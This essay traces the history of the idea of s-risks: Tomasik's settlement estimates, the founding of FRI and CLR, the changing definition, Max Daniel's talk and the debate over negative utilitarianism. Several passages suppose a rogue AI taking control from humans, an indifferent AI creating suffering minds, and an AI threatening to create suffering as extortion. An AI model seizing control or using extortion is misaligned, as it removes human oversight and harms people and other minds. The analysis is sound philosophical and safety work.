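Suppose that humane settlers from Earth would cause 0.5 units of suffering and that aliens would cause 1 unit. Let P be the probability that aliens settle the region if nobody from Earth does. Staying at home then leads to P units of suffering on average, and going leads to 0.5, so going is better if P is above 50%.

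That assumes humane people stay in charge. Tomasik then supposed a 50% chance that competition or a rogue AI would take control from them, and that if this happened, the settlers would cause as much suffering as the aliens.

Earth settles: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

Earth stays at home: P × 1 = P

Going is now better only if P is above 75%. Tomasik found it hard to be so confident that aliens would come, since nobody knows why we have seen no sign of them.

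In a third version, he let a rogue AI cause more or less suffering than ordinary aliens, and assumed that aliens would lose control to their own AIs as often as humans would. The threshold drops to 50% if a rogue AI causes no suffering and rises to 95% if it causes nine units. The risk of a very harmful AI makes settlement from Earth look worse because the aliens, and any AI they might build, may never arrive.

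The result depends heavily on the first number. If humane settlers would cause only 0.1 units of suffering, the threshold in the second version falls from 75% to 55%. If they also had a 90% chance of keeping control, it would fall to 19%, and many people would readily believe that aliens are at least that likely. Tomasik said that the calculations rested on many assumptions and gave them as a main reason for his uncertainty about whether settlement would be good or bad. He also questioned whether humans would be the kinder settlers, since they might create more minds capable of suffering as we do. In their essay on extinction risk, Brauner and Grosse-Holz supported human survival by arguing that the universe might not stay empty without us and that other settlers may be worse.

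### Why he urged compromise

In March 2013 Tomasik wrote on Felicifia that if he had a button to stop the settlement of the galaxy, and had to decide at once, he would press it. In the same post he urged people who agreed with him not to become hostile to supporters of settlement. In the essay he thanks Shulman for encouraging the discussion of cooperation, and says he resisted the idea at first but eventually realised that Shulman was right.

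His reasons are mostly practical. Somebody will probably keep developing the technology, and whoever does will end up with most of the world's power. Opponents of settlement would have only a tiny chance of stopping them. They would have a much better chance of getting part of what they wanted if they offered to let others spread into space in return for safeguards against suffering. They would also gain from a deal in the 30% of cases where settlement reduces suffering anyway.

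He also feared that aggressive campaigners could make preventing suffering, a goal most people already share, as disreputable as the Unabomber had made opposition to technology. So he advised "suffering reducers" to cooperate first and withdraw their help only if the other side made no concessions. This strategy had done well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs repeatedly played the same bargaining game.

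Tomasik also thought that much of the work done to prevent catastrophes might be harmless by his own standards. Most nuclear wars, for example, would leave survivors, who might build a crueller civilisation and then take it into space. He tried to compare the two effects of preventing such a war:

- **Harm from more settlement:** a 0.004 chance of averting a permanent halt to technology × an average harm of 0.4 = 0.0016
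- **Benefit from kinder settlement:** a 0.16 chance of averting a war that civilisation survives × a 5% less barbaric future × a 0.2 chance of settlement = 0.0016

The estimated harm and benefit of preventing nuclear war cancel out, and Tomasik admitted that he had chosen the numbers to produce that result. His estimate of the harm also seems too pessimistic. It assumes that averting a halt always leads to the settlement of a galaxy, though his estimate of the benefit puts the chance of settlement at only one in five. Applying that chance to both estimates reduces the harm to 0.00032, which is much smaller than the benefit.

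In an update dated 19 March 2013, he said he had become less convinced by the post and more worried that people working on extinction risk "may indeed be causing astronomical amounts of net suffering in expectation". Alliances also had a drawback. He guessed that if he brought four people into effective altruism, three might end up working for a large and happy future and only one for less suffering. He called this "a real puzzle" and didn't solve it.

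### Gains from trade

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gave the idea a more general form. He imagined a race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature with all its suffering, and animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. The winner would control a powerful AI and, through it, the future. Each side had a 50% chance of winning and valued victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value of fighting was 50 for both.

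Now suppose they make a deal. The welfarists remove 60% of the suffering wild animals but choose the ones that ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They keep some of every species and perhaps add lifelike robots that don't suffer. If the ecologists find this about 60% as good as winning, both sides get 60 for certain. Both gain because each gives up things that matter less to it in exchange for things that matter more.

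Some agents would do better to fight than to compromise. Tomasik gives the example of someone who values a happy brain by the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give this person a quarter of the maximum value, while a 50% chance of getting all of it has an expected value of half the maximum. People may also refuse to trade sacred values for money, though they sometimes accept another sacred value in exchange.

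A more serious difficulty is that the terms depend on power. Tomasik acknowledged that "might makes right" in any such bargain, and that each side's share should roughly match its chance of winning. The two sides in his example are equally strong, but opponents of space settlement were a handful of people on the internet. A group with a 1% chance of winning can't expect much more than 1% of what is at stake. Compromise looked better for them if their requests, such as not spreading wildlife, required little sacrifice from the other side. Tomasik also warned against settling too early for too little, because he expected the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering to grow.

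He thought the best time to divide up space was before the first probes left. A message from the most distant parts of the Virgo Supercluster would take 110 million years to reach a congress at its centre and return, so a trillion years would allow about ten thousand rounds of talks. Between rounds, nobody could easily check whether those in distant galaxies were keeping their promises.

Ord had suggested something similar on a smaller scale in 2008. Charities on opposite sides of the abortion or gun-control debates could cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause they both supported. In *Moral Trade*, he describes Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria donates several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty. Both think the exchange makes the world better, and neither has to change their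 mind about what matters.

### The founding of FRI

In December 2012, Tomasik was working with friends to create a charity to address wild-animal suffering, and thought he might turn to artificial minds in a few years. He dated the first version of his compromise essay 26 July 2013, the month FRI began. He left Microsoft that year and writes in a short biography that he "helped to start" FRI. The EA Forum describes him as a co-founder.

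FRI's successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, still publishes both *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* and *Gains from Trade through Compromise* on its website. Tomasik remained an adviser and kept writing. He explains in the history of Essays on Reducing Suffering that he felt less urgency than before to carry out his proposals himself, because other people would take up the good ones.

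## Who coined "s-risk", and what did it mean at first?

The idea's long name came from Brian Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. In September 2016, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) shortened it to "suffering risks" and "s-risks" in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, which FRI, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), still publishes. The group later replaced the definition, but the version of the essay now online does not show that it changed.

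### The phrase and the abbreviation

Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined" the term, which is fair for the long phrase. The abbreviation "s-risk" is modeled on "x-risk", and their own essay appears to be the earliest dated text that uses it. Tomasik's essay doesn't establish whether he used it first, because he kept revising it until July 2019. Althaus and Gloor don't say who came up with the abbreviation.

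The new word suited their purpose, which was to urge readers to distinguish suffering risks from existential risks. They described existential risks as risks of "'mere' extinction or failed potential". This is narrower than Bostrom's definition, which also covers permanent tyranny and other miserable futures.

### When the definition changed

In 2016, "s-risk" meant an event that would cause astronomical suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, uses this wording in its old wiki entry, *Suffering risk*, and in a newer entry by ignoranceprior and colleagues, which adds that the suffering must be intense. CLR now compares the suffering with expected future suffering instead of Earth's past suffering.

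The essay must have been edited after August 2019, the last-edit date on its page, because it uses the name Center on Long-Term Risk, which the group adopted in March 2020. An older copy of the organisation's summary, which a bibliography lists under 2019, refers to "astronomical quantities of suffering" where the current one has "cosmically significant amounts".

The definition probably changed in or after March 2020, and most likely in that year, because staff announced the new one under the name CLR. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (MichaelA, 2020) reports that the group repeated the old definition in December 2019 but added that it might change "in the near future". MichaelA still gave the old definition as the typical one in July 2020. In September 2022, Gloor commented under the post that it was outdated.

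This can mislead anyone tracing the idea through citations. DiGiovanni, for example, credits the current definition to "Althaus and Gloor 2016". The definition does appear in that source, but it was written several years after 2016.

In his comment to MichaelA, Gloor gave two reasons for the change. Under the old definition, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants occasionally have headaches could count as an s-risk, because enough headaches would add up to more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Calling it an s-risk seemed to imply that somebody ought to prevent the whole utopia. Gloor said this implication was never intended, but CLR had received a lot of feedback from people who found it off-putting. He also worried that readers would conclude s-risks in general were unimportant if the term covered harms too small to be a priority even for people focused on suffering.

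### Testing both definitions on one case

As an example of an s-risk, Althaus and Gloor give an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones.

The example is an s-risk by the 2016 definition. Roughly 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, so there would be 10¹⁴ unhappy beings for every human in history. But if 10¹⁸ insects are alive at any time, as Tomasik estimated, and insects have existed for some 400 million years, then even at one generation a year there have been about 4 × 10²⁶ of them, forty times the number of victims in the example. Someone who thinks insects suffer can therefore call the example an s-risk only if they suppose that each victim suffers far more than an insect does, which is easy to believe if the victims have minds like ours.

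Under the current definition, the answer depends on how much suffering we expected anyway. The table assumes that a future with about 10³⁵ inhabitants is certain and that all unhappy beings suffer equally.

| Share of inhabitants who would be unhappy without the event | Number unhappy without the event | Increase caused by the event |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million billion | 10²⁰ | 100,000 times the original number |
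| One in a billion | 10²⁶ | 10% |
| One in a million | 10²⁹ | 0.01% |
| One in a thousand | 10³² | 0.00001% |

The event is a large addition in the top row, arguably a significant one in the second, and a negligible one in the other two. The one-in-a-million row matches the million-to-one forecast that Althaus and Gloor rejected as far too optimistic. But even if that forecast were right, their example would increase expected suffering by only 0.01%, so it shouldn't count as an s-risk under the current definition. The example makes much better sense as a leftover from the original text.

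The current definition has another odd result. Suppose a disaster that would create 10³⁰ unhappy beings is almost certain to happen. Our forecast already includes those victims, so the disaster hardly raises expected suffering when it happens. To count it as an s-risk, we have to compare the future with the disaster to the future without it.

Even then, whether something is an s-risk can depend on news about unrelated events. For example, one event might create 10²⁵ unhappy beings, while the only other threat would create 10³⁰ but has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. The expected number of victims from the larger threat is 10²¹, so the smaller event is very significant by comparison. If new evidence raises the chance of the larger threat to 1%, its expected number of victims rises to 10²⁸, a thousand times more than the smaller event would create. The smaller event is then no longer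 an s-risk, although nothing about it has changed. This makes sense for deciding what to work on, but it is awkward for a term that names a kind of event.

### Why expect so much suffering?

Althaus and Gloor expected the future to contain more happiness than suffering on average, if the two are weighted equally. They were less confident that this was true of the median future, the one in the middle when all possible futures are ranked from worst to best. Most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it. For instance, if one future in a hundred scores +1,000 and each of the others scores −1, the average is about +9 even though 99 are bad.

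They suspected that people are too optimistic partly for psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about horrors and tend to think an outcome is more likely if they want it. Working to prevent dystopias can be depressing, while working for utopia is inspiring, and people also want to prevent extinction to save themselves and their families. The victims of an s-risk might be small or strange minds that attract little sympathy.

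This explains why optimists could be wrong but doesn't show that they are. Althaus and Gloor cite research on "optimism bias", but that research mostly concerns people's expectations about their own lives, which are very different from forecasts about galaxies. People who have spent years reading about suffering may be biased toward pessimism. Althaus and Gloor themselves said it would be unfair to explain every optimist's views in this way.

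They next argued that an AI could cause suffering through indifference. Like Tomasik, they thought that an AI with some unrelated goal might still have a use for factories, worker robots and scientific simulations. It would probably also settle space, since control of more matter and energy helps with almost any goal. If making some of the minds involved suffer were even slightly useful, its goals would give it no reason not to. Natural selection, a mindless process, is a precedent of sorts, since it has filled the world with hungry, frightened and injured animals. Althaus and Gloor added that an AI in conflict with a compassionate opponent could threaten to create suffering as a form of extortion.

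They admitted that each of these scenarios is speculative and may be unlikely. Their answer was that there are many of them, and only one has to happen. Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several things will occur. With twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a 1% chance, the probability of at least one is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The argument depends on the routes being independent, but many of those in the essay require computers to be capable of suffering. If there is only a 10% chance that they are, the combined probability of those routes can't exceed 10%, however many we list. Some routes, such as spreading wild animals to other planets, don't have this requirement, so the argument still has some force. But a long list of scenarios isn't enough to show that the total probability is high.

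The best part of the case is the attack on the ratio of 1,000,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor argued that anyone who takes "unknown unknowns" seriously can't be that confident, since the possibility of having misunderstood the situation should bring the forecast closer to an even balance. Suppose I'm 99% sure that the ratio will be a million to one, but allow a 1% chance that happiness and suffering will be equal. If the total amount of experience is the same in both cases, the expected ratio is:

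(0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 199

One percent of doubt has reduced the ratio of happiness to suffering from a million to one to about two hundred to one. Someone who thinks ten units of happiness make up for one of suffering would still favour survival, but someone who requires a thousand no longer would. An optimist could reply that a civilisation that wants happiness will produce much more of it than an indifferent process will produce suffering, which would keep the ratio higher. It is also unclear why an even balance should be the default. Still, the calculation shows how hard it is to justify a ratio as extreme as a million to one.

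### Couldn't there be accidental happiness too?

Althaus and Gloor conceded in a footnote that many of the sources of suffering they described could produce pleasure instead. A large program might contain happy subroutines as well as miserable ones. This matters because the arguments about unlikely routes and unknown unknowns also apply to unplanned happiness.

One of their two replies was that someone who cares at least somewhat more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness will probably think the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit. This is true if the expected amounts of suffering and happiness are close to equal, but it relies on a moral view and doesn't show that suffering will be more common.

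They also argued that what people value is complicated, so fewer arrangements of matter would count as very good than as very bad. Their example is a "Boltzmann brain", a brain that forms by chance from randomly moving particles and soon falls apart. Many people wouldn't care much whether such a brain had a few seconds of intense happiness, because the experience has no connection to anyone's life or plans. They would care a lot more if it spent those seconds in agony. That seems to describe many people's intuitions correctly, but a classical utilitarian, who values pleasure wherever it occurs, would count the happy seconds too, and so has little reason to accept this argument for expecting more bad outcomes than good ones.

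Althaus and Gloor granted that if future decision-makers care about both happiness and suffering, the happiness they could create would probably exceed the suffering anyone could prevent. But they argued that creating a utopia with almost no suffering is like hitting a bullseye, because so much has to go right, and that avoiding the very worst outcomes might be easier. For AI, they suggested "worst-case AI safety", which means trying to make the worst failures less likely instead of relying entirely on complete success.

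### Max Daniel's talk

Max Daniel presented the idea to effective altruists who were new to it in *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, a talk he gave for FRI at the 2017 EA Global conference in Boston. He began with a story from the TV series *Black Mirror*, in which a company copies a woman named Greta into a small computer so that the copy can run her owner's home. When the copy refuses, Matt, whose job is to make the copies obey, speeds up time inside the computer so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

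Daniel's written version makes clear that one person in solitary confinement is not an s-risk. He chose the story because it contains a conscious computer program, Greta, and a man, Matt, who causes extreme suffering without wanting anyone to suffer. Matt only wants Greta to do as she's told. The story would describe an s-risk if it involved huge numbers of Gretas across the universe.

Daniel defined s-risks much as Althaus and Gloor had in 2016, but specified that the suffering must be "severe". In the talk itself he also called it "involuntary". His wording excluded a utopia with headaches, which avoided one of the problems that later led CLR to change the definition. He compared the severity to that of factory farming, where he thought caged chickens had lives so bad that it would be better not to create them.

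He then warned his audience against an argument that the title of his talk might suggest:

1. The best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks.
2. S-risks are the worst risks.
3. So the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks.

Daniel called s-risks the worst because he had defined them as having the greatest scope and severity. That definition covers how bad they would be if they happened, but not how likely they are, whether anyone can prevent them, or how many people are already trying. An effective altruist needs to know all of this before choosing a cause. If s-risks were impossible, for example, working on them would achieve nothing. Daniel said he wasn't accusing anyone of having made the argument.

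### How likely did Daniel think they were?

Daniel claimed that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than human extinction caused by superintelligent AI, which many people in the audience already took seriously. He named two technologies that could plausibly lead to s-risks, artificial minds that can feel and superintelligent AI, and said there might be other routes. He considered neither technology far-fetched. Researchers had already drawn up a roadmap for simulating a whole human brain.

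He agreed that few people would set out to fill the universe with suffering, but he thought it could happen without anyone intending it. The first conscious programs might be more like animals than people and be unable to tell us they are in pain. A paperclip maximiser might run conscious simulations for research or build worker programs that learn through something like pain. Competing groups might also cause terrible suffering to gain an advantage, as countries do in war, even if none of them values suffering for its own sake.

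When a questioner asked why an AI would create minds that suffer instead of minds that feel nothing, Daniel pointed to machine learning, in which programs improve by receiving signals about how well they are doing. He worried that developers might still train programs this way once the programs were capable of suffering, though he didn't claim that the programs of 2017 suffered much. The worry is reasonable, but it assumes that a signal of failure would feel bad to a conscious program, and nobody knows whether it would.

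In the written version, Daniel insisted that his argument was not a form of Pascal's wager. He said the wager relies on an arbitrarily chosen set of ancient books, which give no good reason to think one kind of hell more likely than another. He argued that the case for s-risks instead uses scientific theories and general knowledge of the world to estimate how the future might go.

That answers the charge that s-risks are arbitrary, but it answers the worry that a tiny probability of an enormous harm is dominating the argument only if the probability isn't tiny. Daniel gave no figure and said only that this kind of reasoning "could in principle" show that the risk isn't negligible.

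Daniel's comparison with extinction is also doubtful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity. For this to become an s-risk, the AI must also be able to create conscious minds, have some reason to make them suffer, and do so on a cosmic scale. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the probability is 1.25%, an eighth of the probability of extinction. Other routes to an s-risk, including futures in which humans stay in control, would add to this figure. But each extra condition lowers the odds, so Daniel went too far when he wrote that the burden of proof lies with anyone who worries about extinction from AI and not about s-risks.

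CLR's later position is more cautious. DiGiovanni writes in the group's guide that the worst s-risks seem "much less likely" than human extinction. His claim covers only the worst s-risks, so he and Daniel could both be right.

### From a rival of existential risk to a part of it

Althaus and Gloor had contrasted s-risks with existential risks, but Daniel went back to Bostrom's broad definition of existential risk and introduced s-risks as "a subclass" of it. In 2016, Althaus and Gloor had told readers to check whether, by their own values, the future held enough happiness to make preventing extinction worthwhile. Daniel instead asked people who already wanted to improve the far future to look at a part of the problem they had neglected.

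Daniel argued that some research on AI safety and AI policy was already reducing s-risks by accident, and that researchers could do more by aiming at them directly. In the talk, he imagined a safeguard that would stop an AI from creating conscious simulations even if its designers had lost control of it. The written version has a simpler example, an AI that always shuts down after a thousand years. It might still kill everyone in the first week, but it couldn't cause suffering for billions of years.

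Asteroids and pandemics looked less important from this point of view. They might kill everyone, but they seemed much less likely to lead to anything worse than extinction. So Daniel told listeners who hadn't considered s-risks that they now had a reason to care more about AI relative to other existential risks. An effective altruist could accept this advice without giving up the goal of human survival.

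Calling s-risks a kind of existential risk made the term somewhat less clear, because it put extinction and vast suffering back under one heading, as Althaus and Gloor had complained. Preventing extinction could make some s-risks more likely, since more futures would then contain people able to settle space. But someone who hears that s-risks are existential risks, and that reducing existential risk is good, may conclude that preventing extinction also prevents s-risks.

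Not everyone would count every s-risk as an existential risk. Daniel concedes this in a passage of his written version, revised in June 2019, giving the example of a universe that is one-quarter suffering and three-quarters happiness. MichaelA quoted the passage and listed two common mistakes: treating s-risks as entirely separate from existential risks, and treating them all as existential risks.

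## Does the case for reducing s-risks require negative utilitarianism?

A person can want to reduce s-risks without being a negative utilitarian, and advocates have said so since 2016. But the idea's history helps explain why people associate the two. Brian Tomasik gave extreme suffering vastly more weight than happiness. The Foundational Research Institute published a defence of suffering-focused ethics a month before its essay on s-risks, and its successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, presents them on its website as the first two parts of a series. In the s-risk essay, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote that s-risks should come before extinction risks "in particular" from a suffering-focused perspective. Anyone who reads the series in order encounters the moral view first and could easily mistake it for a premise of the case for reducing s-risks.

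### Ord's objections

In February 2013, before FRI existed, the philosopher and early effective altruist Toby Ord criticised negative utilitarianism in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. He wrote that he was surprised to find friends in the movement who held the view, and he tried to talk them out of it. He was sympathetic to utilitarianism and objected only to giving suffering more weight than happiness. The table lists the four versions of negative utilitarianism he distinguished.

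| Version | What its supporters believe | Ord's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | If a utopia free of suffering lost nearly all its joy, nothing would have got worse |
| Lexical | Happiness counts, but no amount outweighs any suffering | It would be right to ruin a utopia to prevent one pinprick |
| Lexical threshold | Some amounts of suffering are too great for any happiness to outweigh | Somewhere on the scale, a tiny change must make an infinite difference |
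| Weak | Happiness can outweigh suffering, but suffering counts for more | There is no common unit in which suffering could count for "more" |

His argument against thresholds starts with a series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If a million people suffering any pain in the series is only finitely many times worse than a million suffering the next, then a million people in agony is only finitely many times worse than a million pinpricks, and therefore than a single pinprick. A happy year can surely make up for a pinprick, so enough happiness could make up for the agony. Defenders of the threshold must either hold that the difference at some step is not finite or deny that the value of happiness can keep adding up.

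Ord's main argument concerns trades that people make within their own lives. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on well-being. Someone who gives happiness a tenth as much weight as suffering scores the trade at 1 − 5 = −4 and must try to prevent it, even though it would leave everyone better off.

He also repeated R. N. Smart's 1958 objection that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world. He added that, on this view, if most lives contain more bad than good, the best health service is usually the one that saves the fewest people.

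But Ord called it "perfectly reasonable" for a classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, to think that relieving suffering is often the more effective way to do good. Such a utilitarian could work on s-risks if the opportunities were good enough, so Ord's essay gives no reason to reject s-risk work as such.

### The replies to Ord

Ord's critics kept answering him for years. Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, added a "moderate" version to Ord's list. Knutsson's reply the same year began with Ord's remark that he knew of no mainstream philosopher who had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson named several who had endorsed it or something close to it, including Thomas Metzinger, who had proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism", and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who had counted themselves members of the "negative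 utilitarian family". These examples refute Ord's remark, since his definition included the weak version. They are much weaker evidence of support for the strict versions, because Arrhenius and Bykvist only claimed that suffering has greater weight.

Knutsson replied that a threshold can be real without being sharp. Some people are bald and others aren't, even though no single hair makes the difference. He also described a view on which the value of happiness has a ceiling. If all possible happiness is worth at most a million units, it can outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but not two million, and no pinprick makes an infinite difference. A drawback is that making many more people happy adds almost no value near the ceiling.

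Knutsson thought that Ord's everyday examples of trades proved little. Going to the gym may involve no real suffering, and it prevents illness later, so even someone who only wanted to minimise their own suffering might go. This is a good answer to the gym example, but the trade of 5 units for 10 is harder to explain away because Ord specified what people gain and lose.

In response to the objection that negative utilitarianism would favor destroying the world, Knutsson pointed out that classical utilitarianism faces a similar problem. It seems to permit painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people would take their place. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, has granted that many common objections to it have counterparts for classical utilitarianism.

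Magnus Vinding's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) is the most useful reply to Ord for the debate about s-risks. It separates two claims that Ord had treated as one. The first is that suffering matters more than happiness, and the second is that only the total consequences of an act determine whether it is right. Philosophers as different as Epicurus, Schopenhauer and Karl Popper accepted some form of the first claim, and many who accept it reject the second. Those who reject the second can still hold that killing people is wrong, so the objection that reducing suffering would justify destroying the world doesn't apply to them.

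### Gloor's four intuitions

Gloor argued for this broader family of views in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). He described four intuitions rather than defending a complete theory. Any of the four could lead someone to give suffering priority, and he said that most suffering-focused views leave room for other values.

Gloor began with the idea that we should make existing people happy rather than create new happy people. In his example, one planet is empty and another has 1,000 miserable inhabitants. You can fly to the first and create a million happy beings, or fly to the second and give the 1,000 the means to live happily. Gloor expected many people to help the 1,000. Yet most of us would think it wrong to create a million miserable beings to keep 1,000 existing ones happy. We seem to care as much about possible suffering as actual suffering,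 but less about possible happiness than actual happiness.

The next intuition is that nothing can make up for suffering as bad as torture. Gloor asks whether you would rather die painlessly now or endure a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a virtual world. Some people would accept the torture for the bliss, and he grants that this may be rational for them. He doubts that their choice settles what we may do to others. Walking over hot sand to reach the sea is worth it for the person who gets to swim, but it is much less clear that someone with a powerful computer should create one mind that only feels the hot sand and nine that only enjoy the water.

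Gloor then considers the view, common in Buddhism and Epicureanism, that happiness is the absence of suffering. In one thought experiment, a thousand monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them. You can't save them, but you can release a harmless gas that would make them euphoric. Releasing it might be nice, but it hardly seems urgent, whereas turning the mild pain of a thousand people into agony would obviously be terrible.

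His last intuition is that additional happiness matters less as the total grows. He thinks most people would prefer ten billion perfectly happy people to a population a billion times larger whose members suffer a fair amount but still find life worth living. But few people think that adding another tortured person matters less because many others are already being tortured.

The trip to the two planets doesn't isolate the weight of suffering, because it also compares helping the worst-off with creating new people. Ord had warned in 2013 that people might mistake either concern for negative utilitarianism, and he recommended other theories as a better fit for such intuitions. One was prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Gloor lists it among the views that can incorporate his intuitions. The two philosophers therefore disagree less than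 the titles of their work suggest, since a reader could follow Ord's advice, become a strong prioritarian and have a reason to worry about s-risks.

Some alternatives to negative utilitarianism don't support reducing s-risks. If we should care only about people who exist now, the future victims of an s-risk don't count. To include them, the view needs an asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Gloor acknowledged that philosophers have had great difficulty stating such a view without paradoxes.

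### Better tickets or more tickets?

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying more lottery tickets. On that analogy, reducing s-risks improves the tickets we already have, which nearly everyone should welcome, whatever they think of preventing extinction. But someone who expects most possible futures to be wonderful may still do more good by preventing extinction than by averting a rare bad future. Which they should prioritize depends on how likely they think good and bad futures are, and on how they morally weigh happiness against suffering.

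All the numbers in the following example are invented. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If it survives, the future will contain 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, and if it dies out, the future will contain neither. A donor can either raise the chance of survival by one percentage point or cut the suffering in a surviving future by 1%. If the donor's exchange rate is r, the two options are worth:

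Survival: 0.01 × (100 − r) = 1 − 0.01r

Less suffering: 0.8 × 0.01 × r = 0.008r

The two values are equal when r = 1 ÷ 0.018, or about 56. For a classical utilitarian, whose rate is 1, survival is worth 0.99 and less suffering only 0.008. For someone with a rate of 70, survival is worth 0.3 and less suffering 0.56. She should choose to reduce suffering, even though she still thinks humanity's survival is good. Survival becomes bad only at rates above 100.

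The donor with a rate of 70 gives suffering far more weight than happiness, but she is not a strict negative utilitarian, because she thinks enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. If she is a utilitarian, though, Ord would call her a weak negative utilitarian. So whether the case requires negative utilitarianism depends partly on how broadly one uses the label.

The break-even rate also depends on the forecast and on what the same money can buy. In the table, the survival option still adds one percentage point.

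| Cut in suffering for the same money | 10 units of happiness per unit of suffering | 100 units | 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.3 | 93 | 930,000 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 56 | 560,000 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 11 | 110,000 |

A pessimist in the bottom left cell needs to give suffering hardly any extra weight. An optimist in the right-hand column, who accepts the million-to-one forecast that some effective altruists gave Althaus and Gloor, needs an enormous exchange rate even if s-risk work is very cheap. Much of the disagreement between people with moderate values is therefore about the forecast.

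Giving happiness and suffering equal weight can strongly favor increasing the chance of survival over reducing suffering. If the future held 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, a classical utilitarian would gain only 0.8 from abolishing all the suffering in a surviving future, but 0.99 from raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. If the same money raised that chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, she would prefer to spend it on reducing suffering if that could cut suffering by more than about 12%.

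Ord's complaint about units is fair, but it matters less here than it might seem to. If we halve the size of a unit of happiness, the future contains 200 of them and everyone's exchange rate doubles. The break-even rate doubles too, so nobody's decision changes. Problems arise when someone uses one unit for the forecast and another for the exchange rate. DiGiovanni avoids absolute units by comparing people with each other. If A would accept one more case of kidney stones for a thousand more experiences of falling in love, and B wouldn't, B is more suffering-focused.

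### Neglect, moral uncertainty and cooperation

Althaus and Gloor argued that neglect has left easy gains in s-risk work. If they are right, the same reduction in risk costs less, and a donor moves to a lower row of the table. This argument doesn't rely on any special view about suffering. But a problem can also be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it, and DiGiovanni concedes that it may be very hard to tell which actions reduce s-risks centuries from now. He also warns that the field may be less neglected than it looks. For example, reducing political polarisation might make s-risks less likely, and many people already work on that because they want better government.

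Someone unsure about ethics might imagine a "moral parliament", in which each moral view gets seats in proportion to how plausible they find it. The delegates then bargain over what to do. Althaus and Gloor expected the reduction of suffering to get many votes. Suppose classical utilitarians hold 70 of 100 seats and strongly suffering-focused delegates hold the other 30. The larger party could win a straight majority vote and spend everything on survival, but if the parties bargain, the smaller one should get part of the budget or changes to how the larger party pursues survival. This is a good argument for spending something on reducing s-risks, but not for making them the top priority.

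DiGiovanni argues that reducing s-risks is a particularly safe choice under moral uncertainty, because most moral views agree that severe suffering is bad but disagree about what is good. The invented example supports this. At an exchange rate of 1,000, adding a percentage point to the chance of survival scores −9, while cutting suffering scores +8. At a rate of 1, both options have positive scores, so only cutting suffering is good for both people. But its score is tiny for the classical utilitarian, and an option that nobody opposes can still be a low priority for most people.

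Moral uncertainty also gives people a reason to prevent extinction, because survivors can keep reflecting on their values and correct their mistakes. DiGiovanni attributes this version of the option value argument to the philosopher William MacAskill. DiGiovanni replies, much as Brauner and Grosse-Holz had, that s-risks tend to occur in futures where people with ordinary human values have lost control. He adds that even if humans stay in charge, they might settle distant stars before they finish reflecting, and would then find it very hard to coordinate. The reply weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, since nobody can reflect or correct anything after extinction.

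The case for cooperation is different because it assumes people will keep disagreeing. Tomasik had already urged compromise with supporters of space settlement, and Althaus and Gloor told people worried about s-risks to complement efforts to ensure survival instead of opposing them. DiGiovanni gives the example of two groups that lobby governments, one for space exploration and one against it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted money they could have spent on making exploration safer.

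This is a strong reason for people focused on suffering not to obstruct work on extinction. It gives people working on extinction less reason to help those focused on suffering, unless they get something in return or value fairness for its own sake. It also gives an optimist no reason to think s-risks are more important than she thought.

### Gloor's verdicts on extinction and AI

In 2018 Gloor worked out what people should do if they give priority to preventing bad outcomes. He called a moral view "downside-focused" if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. Classical utilitarianism would be downside-focused for someone pessimistic enough about the future, though Gloor thought the future would probably be good by classical utilitarian standards. He guessed that a view becomes downside-focused when it treats reducing extreme suffering as roughly 100 or perhaps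 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

One reader objected that the category of downside-focused views was too mixed to be useful. Someone who thinks no happiness can outweigh any suffering might want the world to end, while someone who gives suffering slightly more weight than happiness might want humanity to settle space. Gloor answered that he was sorting views by the work they support in practice, and that most fall into two large clusters. He thought the second person would usually belong in the upside-focused cluster, with the classical utilitarians.

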